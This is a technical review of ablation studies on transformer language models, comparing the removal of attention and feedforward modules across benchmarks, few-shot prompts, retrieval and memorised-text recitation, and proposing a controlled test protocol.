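These explanations account better for the low importance scores than for why the benchmark results held up after modules were removed. He and colleagues found the same redundancy in randomly initialised models, so part of it must come from the architecture rather than from training. A small change to the stream can still be essential if later modules are sensitive to it. The score does not measure that sensitivity, so only the removal experiments show that most of the selected changes were not needed for these benchmarks.

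Other tasks give different results. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) examined models that turn a document into a single vector for search. When the vector came from the last token, removing attention modules destroyed the models' ability to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones, while removing feedforward modules mostly left it intact. The paper suggests that attention is crucial here because it has to bring the whole document's content to the last token. Removing attention modules did less harm to models that averaged the vectors from all positions.

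Long prompts are another hard case. He and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2-7B on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, with up to 14,000 tokens of examples in the prompt. Removing eight attention modules lowered the average accuracy across prompt lengths from 65.6 to 48.0, a far greater loss than on the ordinary benchmarks. Removing eight feedforward modules instead lowered it to 39.0. Attention is therefore harder to do without when a task depends more on the prompt, but feedforward modules matter on such tasks too.

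Even on one model, the apparent damage can depend on the measure. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removed whole blocks from Llama-2-70B. Accuracy on question-answering benchmarks collapsed when between 40 and 50 percent of the blocks were removed, but prediction loss after brief retraining rose only slowly, even with 80 percent removed. An average over benchmarks can also miss effects on narrower behaviours, such as reciting memorised text.

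### Cutting only the link between the two modules

Removing an attention module has two consequences. The feedforward module in the same block loses part of its input, and all later blocks lose the attention output from the stream. Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, separated these by cutting only the link inside the block. Without normalization, the change is

$$x + \text{Attn}(x) + \text{FFN}(x + \text{Attn}(x)) \;\longrightarrow\; x + \text{Attn}(x) + \text{FFN}(x)$$

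The attention output still reaches later blocks, but the feedforward module beside it no longer receives it.

Kim and colleagues report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. For Llama-2-7B, it was 7.39 in the intact model, 5,340 with every attention module removed and 892 with only the links cut. They conclude that cutting the links preserves a substantial part of the performance. However, the corresponding losses are about 2.0, 8.6 and 6.8 nats, so the increase in loss from cutting the links is 73 percent of the increase from removing attention entirely. For CodeLlama-34B, a model trained to write code, the figure is 45 percent.

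Much of what attention contributes thus seems to depend on the feedforward module that immediately follows. But some of the damage probably occurred because the models had been trained with these links in place. When Kim and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model without any of the links except the first, its perplexity was 17.98, compared with 17.75 for the normal design. A model can evidently learn to do without most of the links, even though a model trained with them fails when they are removed.

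The first attention module was also unusually important. Removing it alone raised CodeLlama-34B's perplexity from 1.80 to 4.56, whereas removing any one of the others raised it to only 1.81 on average. Yet removing all of them raised it to 1,485. This is the negative interaction described earlier, in which removing modules together harms performance far more than their individual removals would suggest.

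### Fair comparisons and selected modules

He and colleagues mainly compare attention and feedforward modules by the number of modules removed. Because feedforward modules are larger, this comparison favours the conclusion that they matter more. The module sizes allow a rough comparison by the number of parameters removed instead.

| Model | Removed | Parameters removed (billions) | Points lost |
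|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 attention modules | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 feedforward modules | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 16 attention modules | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8 feedforward modules | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 40 attention modules | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8 feedforward modules | 5.6 | 1.4 |

Attention is still easier to remove from Llama-2-13B, but there is almost no difference in Mistral-7B, and feedforward modules are easier to remove from Llama-2-70B. Which type is easier to remove can also depend on how much we remove. Llama-2-70B lost 0.1 points without 32 attention modules (4.8 billion parameters), but 0.7 points without four feedforward modules (2.8 billion).

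Removing eight attention modules made Mistral-7B 23 percent faster, while removing eight of the larger feedforward modules made it only 6 percent faster. During generation, attention has to compare each new token with all earlier ones and keep their keys and values in memory. Removing attention is clearly the better way to speed up a model, though how much better depends on the hardware and the length of the text.

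Which of these units to use depends on the question. Counting modules suits questions about the model's design, such as whether every block needs its own attention module, while counting parameters suits questions about how efficiently each kind of module uses its weights.

Another objection is that He and colleagues removed the modules they expected to matter least, and this choice affected the result. On four benchmarks, Mistral-7B averaged 66.9 after losing the eight lowest-scoring attention modules, almost the same as the intact model, but 49.6 in a control experiment that removed eight attention modules at random. Removing the eight lowest-scoring feedforward modules gave an average of 46.0, so removing random attention modules lowered performance nearly as much as removing carefully selected feedforward modules. Some of the random sets may have included the first attention module, which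 would lower their average.

The choice of which modules to remove may also explain a large disagreement over feedforward modules. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* cites a 2024 study in which removing four of them reduced Mistral's MMLU accuracy from over 60 percent to less than 30 percent. Accuracy was still 61.7 percent when He and colleagues removed four.

He and colleagues have a good reply to the objection, because they used the same rule for both kinds of module. Their result therefore fairly compares the least important attention modules with the least important feedforward modules, as far as the rule can identify them. It shows that these models contain many attention modules that they hardly need for the benchmarks, but not that an average attention module matters less than an average feedforward module.

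### Self-repair

The remaining objection is that a model may compensate for a missing module. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention module, another often made up for part of the loss. They also found that some late feedforward modules lower the score of the leading answer, but lower it less when an ablation has already weakened that answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair after ablating single heads and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

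Suppose an attention module raises the logit of "Rome" by 3 and a later module responds by lowering it by 2. If we ablate the attention module, the later module no longer lowers the logit. The logit therefore falls by only 1, although the attention module's direct effect was 3.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works like this, so that an ablation releases opposition that was present all along. In four language models that judged statements as true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the dose to these neurons and measured how later components responded. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions mostly followed straight lines:

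$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $b$ is a component's own contribution to the verdict and $\gamma$ is its fixed response to the signal from the important neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as the signal weakened.

This is good evidence for standing opposition in the true-or-false task, but it doesn't establish Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has one explanation. They selected components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, which may have made opposition unusually common. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found two kinds of response to ablating retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a text. Heads that normally suppress copied tokens increased their contribution to the answer when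 they lost only their direct input from the retrieval heads. Backup heads increased theirs only after full ablation, so their response must depend on less direct routes.

Modules often oppose each other even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive blocks add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each block partly reversed the previous block's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Both attention and feedforward modules contributed to this reversal. This is also a problem for He and colleagues' importance score, because a module that greatly changes the stream's direction can score highly even if the next block undoes much of the change.

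Whether self-repair makes ablation misleading depends on what we want to measure. If we want to know whether a model needs a module, the measurement should include compensation, because the model does not need a module it can replace. In the "Rome" example, the fall of 1 also correctly measures the module's total effect, because the later module's opposing contribution results from the first module's output. But the fall is a poor measure of the first module's direct contribution, which is 3.

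If models compensate better for lost attention modules than for lost feedforward modules, self-repair could explain why attention is easier to remove. He and colleagues did not measure whether models do this. Compensation also has limits. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M, a small language model. By the tenth removal, the suppression of copied tokens had fallen almost to zero, so little was left to reduce as a way of compensating. A similar limit might explain why Llama-3-8B tolerated the loss of 12 attention modules but not 16.

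## Zero-shot and few-shot tests of the same removal

The removal experiments on large models averaged results from prompts with no demonstrations and prompts with as many as 25. A model can use demonstrations only through attention, so removing attention modules can lower a few-shot score even if the model is still as good at the underlying task. Testing the same removal with and without demonstrations partly separates the loss of task ability from the loss of the ability to use demonstrations. Several such tests suggest that some attention heads matter mainly because they let the model use demonstrations. But on a 66-billion-parameter model, removing feedforward modules seemed to do more harm when the prompt included demonstrations.

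### Why demonstrations confound the comparison

A solved example can help a model by identifying the task, showing which words count as answers, and sometimes containing part of the answer. Without examples, a model given "I like this movie. Sentiment:" may detect that the review is favourable and still continue with "four stars". Eight examples that end in "positive" or "negative" show it which words to use.

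This effect can be very large. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B labeled 76.20 percent of queries correctly across six classification datasets when given eight demonstrations, but only 0.30 percent when given none. Guessing among the allowed labels would have scored far more than 0.30 percent, so the model was almost never producing a label at all. Its internal vectors still differed between classes, however. A simple linear classifier, trained on the vectors for half of the queries and tested on the other half, separated the classes almost as well without demonstrations as with them.

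A few-shot score mixes skill at the task with skill at using examples, and the mixture varies from task to task. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested models on Ukrainian text. Adding examples to the prompt raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 47.5 points when it sorted news by topic, but by only 5.1 points when it predicted the outcomes of court cases. An ablation that removed only the model's ability to use examples would look about nine times as harmful on the news task as on the court task.

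### A two-way design

Suppose researchers remove a set of attention modules from a model, then restore them and remove a set of feedforward modules instead. They test the intact model and the two reduced versions on the same questions, with no demonstrations and with five. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 60 | 75 | 15 |
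| Without the attention modules | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Without the feedforward modules | 45 | 60 | 15 |

With five demonstrations, removing the attention modules costs 17 points and removing the feedforward modules costs 15, so attention looks slightly more important. Without demonstrations, the losses are 5 and 15 points, so the feedforward modules look three times as important. The attention loss grows by

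$$(75 - 58) - (60 - 55) = 17 - 5 = 12$$

Demonstrations add 15 points to the full model's score but only 3 to the score of the model without attention modules, which gives the same difference of 12 points. So 12 of the 17 points lost by removing attention come from lost use of demonstrations, and the other 5 come from damage that also appears zero-shot. Removing the feedforward modules makes the model worse at the task, but demonstrations still add 15 points.

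This calculation treats every percentage point as equal, although a rise from 90 to 95 may be harder than a rise from 50 to 55. As a check, we can repeat it in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the proportion of correct answers. The gains are then 0.69 for the full model, 0.12 without the attention modules and 0.61 without the feedforward modules, so the conclusion about attention holds. Changing the scale doesn't help if a damaged model is guessing in both conditions, because its accuracy can't fall any further.

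"Lost use of demonstrations" can also mean several things. The damaged model may no longer find the labels in the examples, or it may find them but fail to infer the task. It may also handle all long prompts badly, even those without demonstrations.

### Removing heads and feedforward modules from OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues tested OPT-66B on 14 tasks with zero, one and five demonstrations. For each task and number of demonstrations, they ranked the model's components by importance and removed them 10 percent at a time, starting with the least important.

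They scored the two kinds of component differently. For the 64 feedforward modules, they removed each one alone and recorded the change in accuracy. The model has 4,608 attention heads, too many for this method, so they estimated each head's importance from a gradient:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\, a_h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_h} \right|$$

Here $a_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the correct answer. The derivative gives the rate at which the loss changes with the output, so multiplying it by the output approximates the effect of setting the output to zero. One forward and one backward pass over the data are enough to score every head, but the estimate can be poor if the loss does not change linearly with the output.

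Bansal and colleagues could remove about 70 percent of the attention heads, or roughly 15 billion parameters, before average accuracy changed much. They could remove about 20 percent of the feedforward modules, or 8.5 billion parameters, when the prompt had no demonstrations, but only 10 percent when it had one or five. This is the opposite of the invented example, where demonstrations made removing attention more harmful and did not change the effect of removing feedforward modules.

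Removing single modules gave a similar result. With zero or one demonstration, the model performed about as well or better on most tasks when any one of its first 30 or so feedforward modules was removed. With five demonstrations, some of these early modules became important for most tasks. They may help prepare the demonstrations for later attention heads, but Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

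The ranking of heads changed with the number of demonstrations, so the unchanged limit for heads doesn't show that demonstrations are irrelevant to attention. The rank correlation between the zero-shot and five-shot rankings was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A head that reads demonstrations could be removed early in the zero-shot test but kept in the five-shot test. In each test, some set of about 30 percent of the heads was enough, but the two sets may differ, and the two-way design requires removing the same heads in both tests.

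The choice of units also makes attention look more dispensable. Each attention module in OPT-66B has 72 heads, and smaller units make it easier to find parts that can be removed with little effect. Dividing the feedforward modules into groups of neurons would make the comparison fairer.

Bansal and colleagues also removed attention heads and feedforward modules together. Without demonstrations, removing 70 percent of the heads and 20 percent of the feedforward modules lowered average accuracy by 5 points. With one demonstration, removing 70 percent of the heads and 10 percent of the feedforward modules lowered it by 6 points. With five, removing 60 percent of the heads and 20 percent of the feedforward modules lowered it by 4 points. That 20 percent is twice the limit found in the separate five-shot test of feedforward modules. The difference between limits of 10 and 20 percent is also a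 single step in the procedure, so it is weak evidence that demonstrations make feedforward modules more important.

### Closed-book, open-book and overriding tests

Changing where the answer comes from is another way to separate recall from the use of context. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used four kinds of test in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*.

In a closed-book test, the model must answer a question such as "Who is the author of the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" from its weights. In an open-book test, the prompt includes a passage that names the author, Jack Higgins. The model can then either copy the answer or recall it. An overriding test rules out recall by supplying a passage with a made-up answer and counting only that answer as correct. In a function-learning test, the prompt contains 32 examples, each pairing four whole numbers with a label. The model must then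 label a new set of numbers, and stored facts don't help because the labels follow a randomly generated rule.

Jin and colleagues first pruned attention and feedforward modules together in four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They used SparseGPT, which removes individual weights and adjusts the rest to keep each matrix's output close to the original. The table gives the largest share of weights they could remove while keeping average accuracy within 5 percent of its original value.

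| Test | Source of the answer | Removable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Weights | 30–40% |
| Open-book | Passage or weights | 50–60% |
| Overriding | Passage | 70% |
| Function learning | Examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

Recall was therefore more easily damaged than the use of information in the prompt. Pruning even improved OPT-30B's accuracy on the overriding test by 9.7 percent. It may have weakened the memorised answer that competed with the passage, but Jin and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

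Jin and colleagues then pruned attention and feedforward modules separately, but only in LLaMA-13B and only on closed-book questions and the simplest function-learning task, in which a linear boundary separates two classes. Pruning the same share of either kind of module harmed function learning about equally. Feedforward pruning did more harm on closed-book questions, where they reported an extra 14 percent loss of accuracy at 60 percent pruning.

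This supports only half of the common claim, since feedforward modules mattered more for recall but attention did not matter more for learning from the prompt. However, the comparison is between removing equal shares of each module type, and LLaMA-13B's feedforward modules have about twice as many parameters as its attention modules. Per weight removed, attention pruning did more harm to function learning, and the gap in recall would be smaller.

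The closed-book prompt also began with one solved question, so the test was not quite zero-shot. The question asked what a bothy is in Scotland, and the answer given was "House". Pruning attention could have lowered the score by making this example less useful. This effect would exaggerate attention's role in recall, so it cannot explain why pruning feedforward modules did more harm.

Jin and colleagues did not prune attention and feedforward modules separately on the open-book and overriding tests, so the most useful comparison is missing. The overriding results, together with the closed-book results, would have tested the common claim on similar questions.

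### Which heads use the demonstrations

Experiments on individual heads give stronger evidence that some attention heads specialise in using examples. Yang and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they attended from the end of a query to the labels in the examples, and classed the top 10 percent as induction heads. Ablating these heads in Llama-2-70B lowered eight-shot accuracy from 80.57 percent to 2.50 percent. Ablating the same number of random heads lowered it only to 79.13 percent.

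Yang and colleagues found that, without demonstrations, ablating the induction heads had practically no effect on how well a linear classifier could separate the classes, or on how closely the differences between the classes matched the direction in which the model distinguishes the label words. They did not use accuracy as the measure because zero-shot accuracy was already close to zero and could hardly fall.

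This result is partly due to how the heads were chosen, since heads selected for attending to demonstration labels have none to attend to in a zero-shot prompt. It still shows that these heads do little else that matters for classification. By contrast, ablating previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, lowered eight-shot accuracy to 33.11 percent and also harmed the zero-shot measures. Some attention heads are therefore necessary for processing the query itself.

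Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, came to a different conclusion about induction heads after comparing them with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then inserted that average while the model processed a prompt whose demonstrations had shuffled answers, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

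In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, ablating function-vector heads lowered ten-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads. Heads that scored high as one type also tended to score fairly high as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations but left the top 2 percent of heads of the other type intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it a lot.

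The two studies may disagree mainly about which heads to call induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt used repeated sequences of random tokens to identify them, whereas Yang and colleagues used attention to labels in real tasks. A head that carries label information from the demonstrations could count as an induction head in one study and a function-vector head in the other. Yang and colleagues also found that adding the average output of their induction heads to a zero-shot run greatly improved accuracy, as adding function vectors does.

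The result also depends on how researchers measure in-context learning. Ablating induction heads usually did more harm than ablating function-vector heads on Olsson and colleagues' score, which compares the loss early and late in a text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same reversal in three more models. Predicting the later part of a long text and learning a task from ten examples therefore depend on partly different heads.

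Yin and Steinhardt's main ablations did not include a zero-shot condition, so they do not show whether function-vector heads also help when the prompt contains no examples. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) comes closer to the two-way design. It reports how ablating 1 or 3 percent of the heads changes the benefit from in-context learning in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, with random heads as a control. Yin and Steinhardt argue, though, that such results may come from induction heads that also act as function-vector heads. None of these experiments provides matching numbers for feedforward modules.

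### Hiding the examples and matching their length

Blocking attention to the demonstrations is more selective than ablating whole heads, because the heads can still attend to the rest of the prompt. Ovcharov tried this on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the few models whose accuracy fell when the prompt included demonstrations. On the news task, the model scored 58.3 percent without demonstrations and 55.9 percent with them. When Ovcharov zeroed the final token's attention to all demonstration tokens, accuracy rose to 59.3 percent.

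Ovcharov concludes that the content of the demonstrations harmed the model, while their length helped it. The evidence is weak. With only 204 test questions, the three scores correspond to 119, 114 and 121 correct answers, and the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The experiment also used a single model with weights compressed to four bits. The mask covered only the final token, so the question's tokens could still attend to the demonstrations and pass information on. A complete test would need to block attention to the demonstrations from every later position.

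The study's other control is more useful for removal experiments. Few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as zero-shot prompts, so a difference between the two could come from length alone. Ovcharov replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length and measured how far the model's internal vector moved from its zero-shot value. Random text moved the vector 79 percent as far as real demonstrations did in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 11 percent as far in Qwen3-32B. The abstract gives a range of 40 to 79 percent across models, but in the paper's table, nine of the 12 models were below 40 percent.

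Measuring accuracy with the random-text control could show whether a model without certain attention modules can no longer use examples or is simply disrupted by long prompts. Ovcharov applied the control only to internal vectors. Random text differs from demonstrations in grammar and word frequency as well as meaning, so examples with shuffled answers make a valuable second control.

### What a zero-shot prompt still contains

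Zero-shot prompts still contain context. The model has to connect the words of the question, follow any instructions and, in a multiple-choice test, match each option to its letter. Removing attention modules can therefore lower a zero-shot knowledge score even when the knowledge remains in the weights.

Hybrid models replace most ordinary attention modules with linear attention or a similar mechanism, which compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed each kind of attention in turn from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25 percent, fell from 48.9 percent to 21.4 percent without the six ordinary attention modules and to 25.0 percent without the 18 linear ones. The model may have lost only the ability to read the question or choose a letter, so these results don't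 show that both kinds of attention store the facts.

On HellaSwag, where the model chooses a plausible continuation of a short text, accuracy fell from 51.6 percent to 34.1 percent without ordinary attention and to 26.8 percent without linear attention. The relative importance of the two kinds of attention thus depended on the benchmark, even though both are multiple-choice.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, avoided the difficulty with a task whose answer depends only on the prompt. Their prompts listed eight arbitrary pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. They compared this retrieval task with the average of six zero-shot benchmarks that focus on knowledge, and adjusted both scores for guessing:

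$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{full model's accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

The full model scores 1 on this scale, and guessing scores 0. When Zeng and colleagues kept only the first 24 of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 blocks, the model scored 0.94 on retrieval but only 0.47 on knowledge. Retrieval stayed at the level of guessing until they included the twentieth block, which contains an ordinary attention module, and then jumped to 0.67. Knowledge improved gradually as they kept more blocks.

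Neither test used demonstrations, yet the scores differed widely, so the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of how much a task depends on context. Cutting off the last blocks removes both attention and feedforward modules, so we can't tell from this result which kind caused the loss of knowledge.

Other hybrid results link retrieval more directly to attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found that removing ordinary attention from three hybrid models reduced retrieval accuracy to zero. Keeping 15 percent of the heads preserved nearly perfect retrieval and 84 percent of MMLU performance. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), a hybrid with only ten attention heads reached 101.3 percent of the original transformer's average on knowledge-focused tasks and 95.0 percent on tasks that rely heavily on retrieval.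 But that hybrid was trained to imitate the transformer, so its score doesn't show how the transformer would perform if it lost its other heads without further training. Unlike ordinary transformers, hybrids can also move information between positions without attention.

A formatting error can also look like lost knowledge. If the scoring program accepts only "Rome" and an ablated model writes "The city is Rome", the program marks the answer wrong even though the model recalled the fact. Demonstrations often prevent this error, so removing the attention modules that process them may seem to remove the fact. Jin and colleagues reduced this risk by including one solved question, but their scoring still required an exact match.

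### Likelihood scores and generated answers

Researchers can avoid many format errors by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of answers instead of scoring the text it generates. They take the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, so the model can be correct even if it would have written something else.

Suppose that after "The Colosseum is in", an intact model gives "Rome" a logit of 9, "Paris" 5 and "the" 4. After an ablation, the logits are 4, 3 and 6. If the listed answers are "Rome" and "Paris", likelihood scoring marks both models correct. With generation, the ablated model writes "the", and the scoring program will probably mark it wrong. The ablated model still ranks "Rome" above "Paris", but the ablation has damaged its ability to produce that answer.

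In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed blocks one at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU. Under likelihood scoring, performance fell sharply only when one of the earliest blocks was removed. When the models had to generate their answers, removing any one of many middle and late blocks also caused a large drop.

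Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood tests seriously underestimate the damage, which is true for anyone who wants to generate text with the smaller model. Their further conclusion, that reasoning and long-range coherence depend on the middle and late blocks, is less certain, because generated answers can also fail when the model uses the wrong format or repeats itself. Small errors also accumulate. If an ablated model makes a mistake that ruins the answer on 1 percent of tokens, only about 37 percent of its 100-token answers will contain no such mistake, even if the model has lost no particular fact or skill.

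They also tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on science questions with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. With the evidence, accuracy was higher and usually fell less when they removed a block. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that pruning harms a model's ability to recall answers from memory more than its ability to use answers in the prompt. But removing whole blocks doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the attention modules and how much from the feedforward modules.

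Likelihood is usually the better measure for studying where a model stores knowledge, because it can detect a fact that the model no longer expresses well. Generation is needed to test multi-step reasoning and to judge whether the model is still usable. If accuracy falls on only one of these measures, the difference helps identify what the ablation damaged.

### A test protocol

An experiment on an ordinary transformer could combine these controls as follows.

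1. Choose the modules to remove on separate data, and remove the same modules in every test. Compare attention and feedforward sets with equal numbers of modules, then sets with equal numbers of parameters. Include several randomly chosen sets.
2. Prepare closed-book, open-book and overriding versions of each question. Do not list answer options in the prompt.
3. Give each version with no demonstrations, with five correct demonstrations, with the same five after shuffling their answers, and with random text of the same length.
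4. Score each response by likelihood over a fixed list of candidate answers and by generation. For generated answers, accept any clear statement of the right answer and count unusable responses separately.
5. For each removal, calculate how much the gain from correct demonstrations shrinks, in percentage points and in log odds.

If removing attention modules reduces the gain from correct demonstrations but hardly changes the zero-shot score or the score with random text, the model has lost some of its ability to use examples. If random text lowers the score by as much as the gain from correct demonstrations shrinks, prompt length is the more likely problem. If only the generated answers get worse, the problem is probably expression or format.

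The common claim would gain support if removing feedforward modules mainly lowered closed-book likelihood scores, while removing attention modules mainly lowered overriding scores. A drop in closed-book scores after removing attention would still be ambiguous, because recall also requires attention.

Such an experiment also needs many questions. If each of the four scores came from a different set of 204 questions, the 12-point effect in the invented example would have a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 questions per condition, the standard error would be about 2 points. Using the same questions in every condition would usually reduce the standard error further.

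## Removing modules to locate particular behaviours

Some researchers remove modules to find which part of a model is responsible for a particular behaviour, such as reciting training data. A drop in that behaviour is weak evidence by itself, because the removal may have harmed everything the model does. The researchers also have to show that the model's other behaviours remain.

### Single and double dissociation

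A single dissociation is a removal that harms one behaviour and spares another. Suppose disabling an attention module cuts a model's recitation of training text from 90 percent to 10 percent but leaves its score on a multiple-choice test unchanged. The module may be responsible for recitation, or recitation may be more fragile than answering multiple-choice questions, in which case equal damage anywhere in the model would have had the same effect.

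A double dissociation adds the reverse result for another module, as in these invented scores.

| Removed | Recall from the weights | Use of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 80 |
| Some attention modules | 75 | 40 |
| Some feedforward modules | 40 | 75 |

The two removals must differ in kind, because different amounts of general damage can't explain this table. Removing attention reduced use of the prompt more, while removing feedforward modules reduced recall more. If the removals differed only in how much damage they did, and both scores could only fall as damage grew, the more damaging removal would have lowered both scores at least as much as the other did.

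This argument only requires each removal to harm one of the two behaviours more than the other removal does. Each may also harm the other behaviour, which matters for transformers because recall also depends on attention. Jin and colleagues found only half of this pattern when they pruned LLaMA-13B. The two kinds of pruning differed in their effect on fact recall but hardly at all in their effect on learning from the prompt.

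Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a model has separate parts for the two behaviours. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites 1993 simulations by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage to a small network with no separate modules produced crossed deficits.

None of the four studies described here contains a double dissociation between attention and feedforward modules, so general damage to the model might explain the results of each.

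### Bypassing attention while a model recites training text

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tested whether models need attention to recite memorised text. They decided against setting a module's output to zero, because they found that this changes the vectors reaching the feedforward module so much that the model can produce gibberish. Instead, they replaced the matrix of attention weights with the identity matrix in every head of a block. Each position then attends only to itself, and a head's output becomes

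$$\text{head}_i = x_i W_V W_O$$

The value and output matrices still act on the position's own vector, and the feedforward module and normalization stay in place, so the block loses only the information from other positions.

Menta and colleagues used six models from two families, GPT-Neo (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) and Pythia (1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion). Both families were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so researchers can check whether an output comes from the training data. For each family, they collected 15,000 passages, more than 90 percent of which every model in the family could reproduce. They gave the GPT-Neo models the first 150 tokens of a passage and had them generate the next 50, while the Pythia models received 32 tokens and generated 32. The models always chose the most probable next token.

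They measured memorisation in three ways:

- Exact match is the share of passages that the model continues without a single error.
- Token accuracy is the share of generated tokens that match the original at the same place.
- Completion entropy adds up the model's uncertainty about each token of the continuation. It is low when the model is nearly certain of every next token, as it usually is with memorised text.

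Five benchmarks measured general ability: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag, PIQA, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and prediction of Wikipedia text. The paper doesn't report whether the benchmark prompts contained examples, so some of the scores may partly measure the use of examples.

Menta and colleagues then bypassed attention in one block of each model at a time. Bypassing it in early blocks lowered performance on the benchmarks. Bypassing it in later blocks prevented the models from reciting passages word for word but did little harm to benchmark performance. They conclude that attention modules in later blocks are primarily responsible for memorisation, while those in earlier blocks are crucial for reasoning and general ability.

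They support this with a bound on how much a bypass can change a block's output at the last position $n$. Normally, the attention module averages the vectors $x_i$ with weights $a_{ni}$, whereas the bypassed module returns $x_n$ itself. If we ignore the value and output matrices, as the proof does, the difference is

$$x_n - \sum_i a_{ni}x_i = \sum_{i \ne n} a_{ni}(x_n - x_i)$$

Its length is at most $M(1 - a_{nn})$, where $M$ is the greatest distance between $x_n$ and any other position's vector. The proof also replaces the feedforward module with a linear map $W$, which, together with the residual connection, can stretch the difference by a factor of at most $1 + \lVert W \rVert$. The change in the block's output is therefore at most

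$$(1 + \lVert W \rVert)\, M\, (1 - a_{nn}) + e$$

where $e$ accounts for the error of the linear approximation. The change must be small if the last token already attends mostly to itself.

Another theorem compares bypassing one block with bypassing the next. If bypassing the earlier block changes the last position's vector by $D$, the change after the following block is at most $(1 + \lVert W \rVert)(1 + a_{nn})D$, where $W$ and $a_{nn}$ are from the following block. For example, let $M = 4$, $a_{nn} = 0.75$ and $\lVert W \rVert = 1$ in both blocks, and let $e$ be zero. Bypassing the later block changes the output by at most 2. Bypassing the earlier block also changes that block's output by at most 2, but the later block can increase this change to as much as 7.

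Both numbers are only upper limits, so they don't prove that early bypasses do more damage. The actual changes could be 1 for the earlier block and 2 for the later one. The bound for the earlier block also covers only the change at the last position. The identity matrix changes the vectors at other positions too, and attention in the next block can pass those changes on.

Menta and colleagues explain their results by saying that late bypasses cause smaller changes, which are enough to prevent exact recitation but not to impair general ability. On this explanation, the same kind of damage affects both behaviours, and recitation fails with less of it. The explanation therefore gives no reason to think that late attention has a special role in memorisation.

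The recitation metrics are probably more sensitive to damage than the benchmarks. If damage made a model miss 5 percent of tokens at random, its exact match would fall to 8 percent for a 50-token continuation and 19 percent for a 32-token one. Token accuracy is also sensitive, because one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the continuation. The benchmark scores, by contrast, had little room to fall. GPT-Neo-1.3B scored below 40 percent on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25 percent.

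Completion entropy and the Wikipedia test are better evidence. Both feed the model the original text at every step, so its errors don't accumulate, and the Wikipedia test can detect small amounts of general damage. It would also be useful to have the model copy 50 tokens from earlier in the prompt, which demands the same precision as recitation but doesn't require the model to have memorized the text. If late bypasses ruined recitation but not copying, fragility would be a much less likely explanation.

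As expected, the results show that feedforward modules can't produce memorised text on their own. More surprisingly, the models still needed attention in late blocks, even though many earlier blocks could already have gathered the necessary information.

It is still unclear where the text is stored. A late attention head might bring in a cue that a feedforward module needs to produce the next token, or its value and output matrices might convert earlier tokens directly into the continuation. The bypass disables both mechanisms. Menta and colleagues did not remove feedforward modules in the same way, so we don't know whether doing so in late blocks would have harmed recitation more, less or equally.

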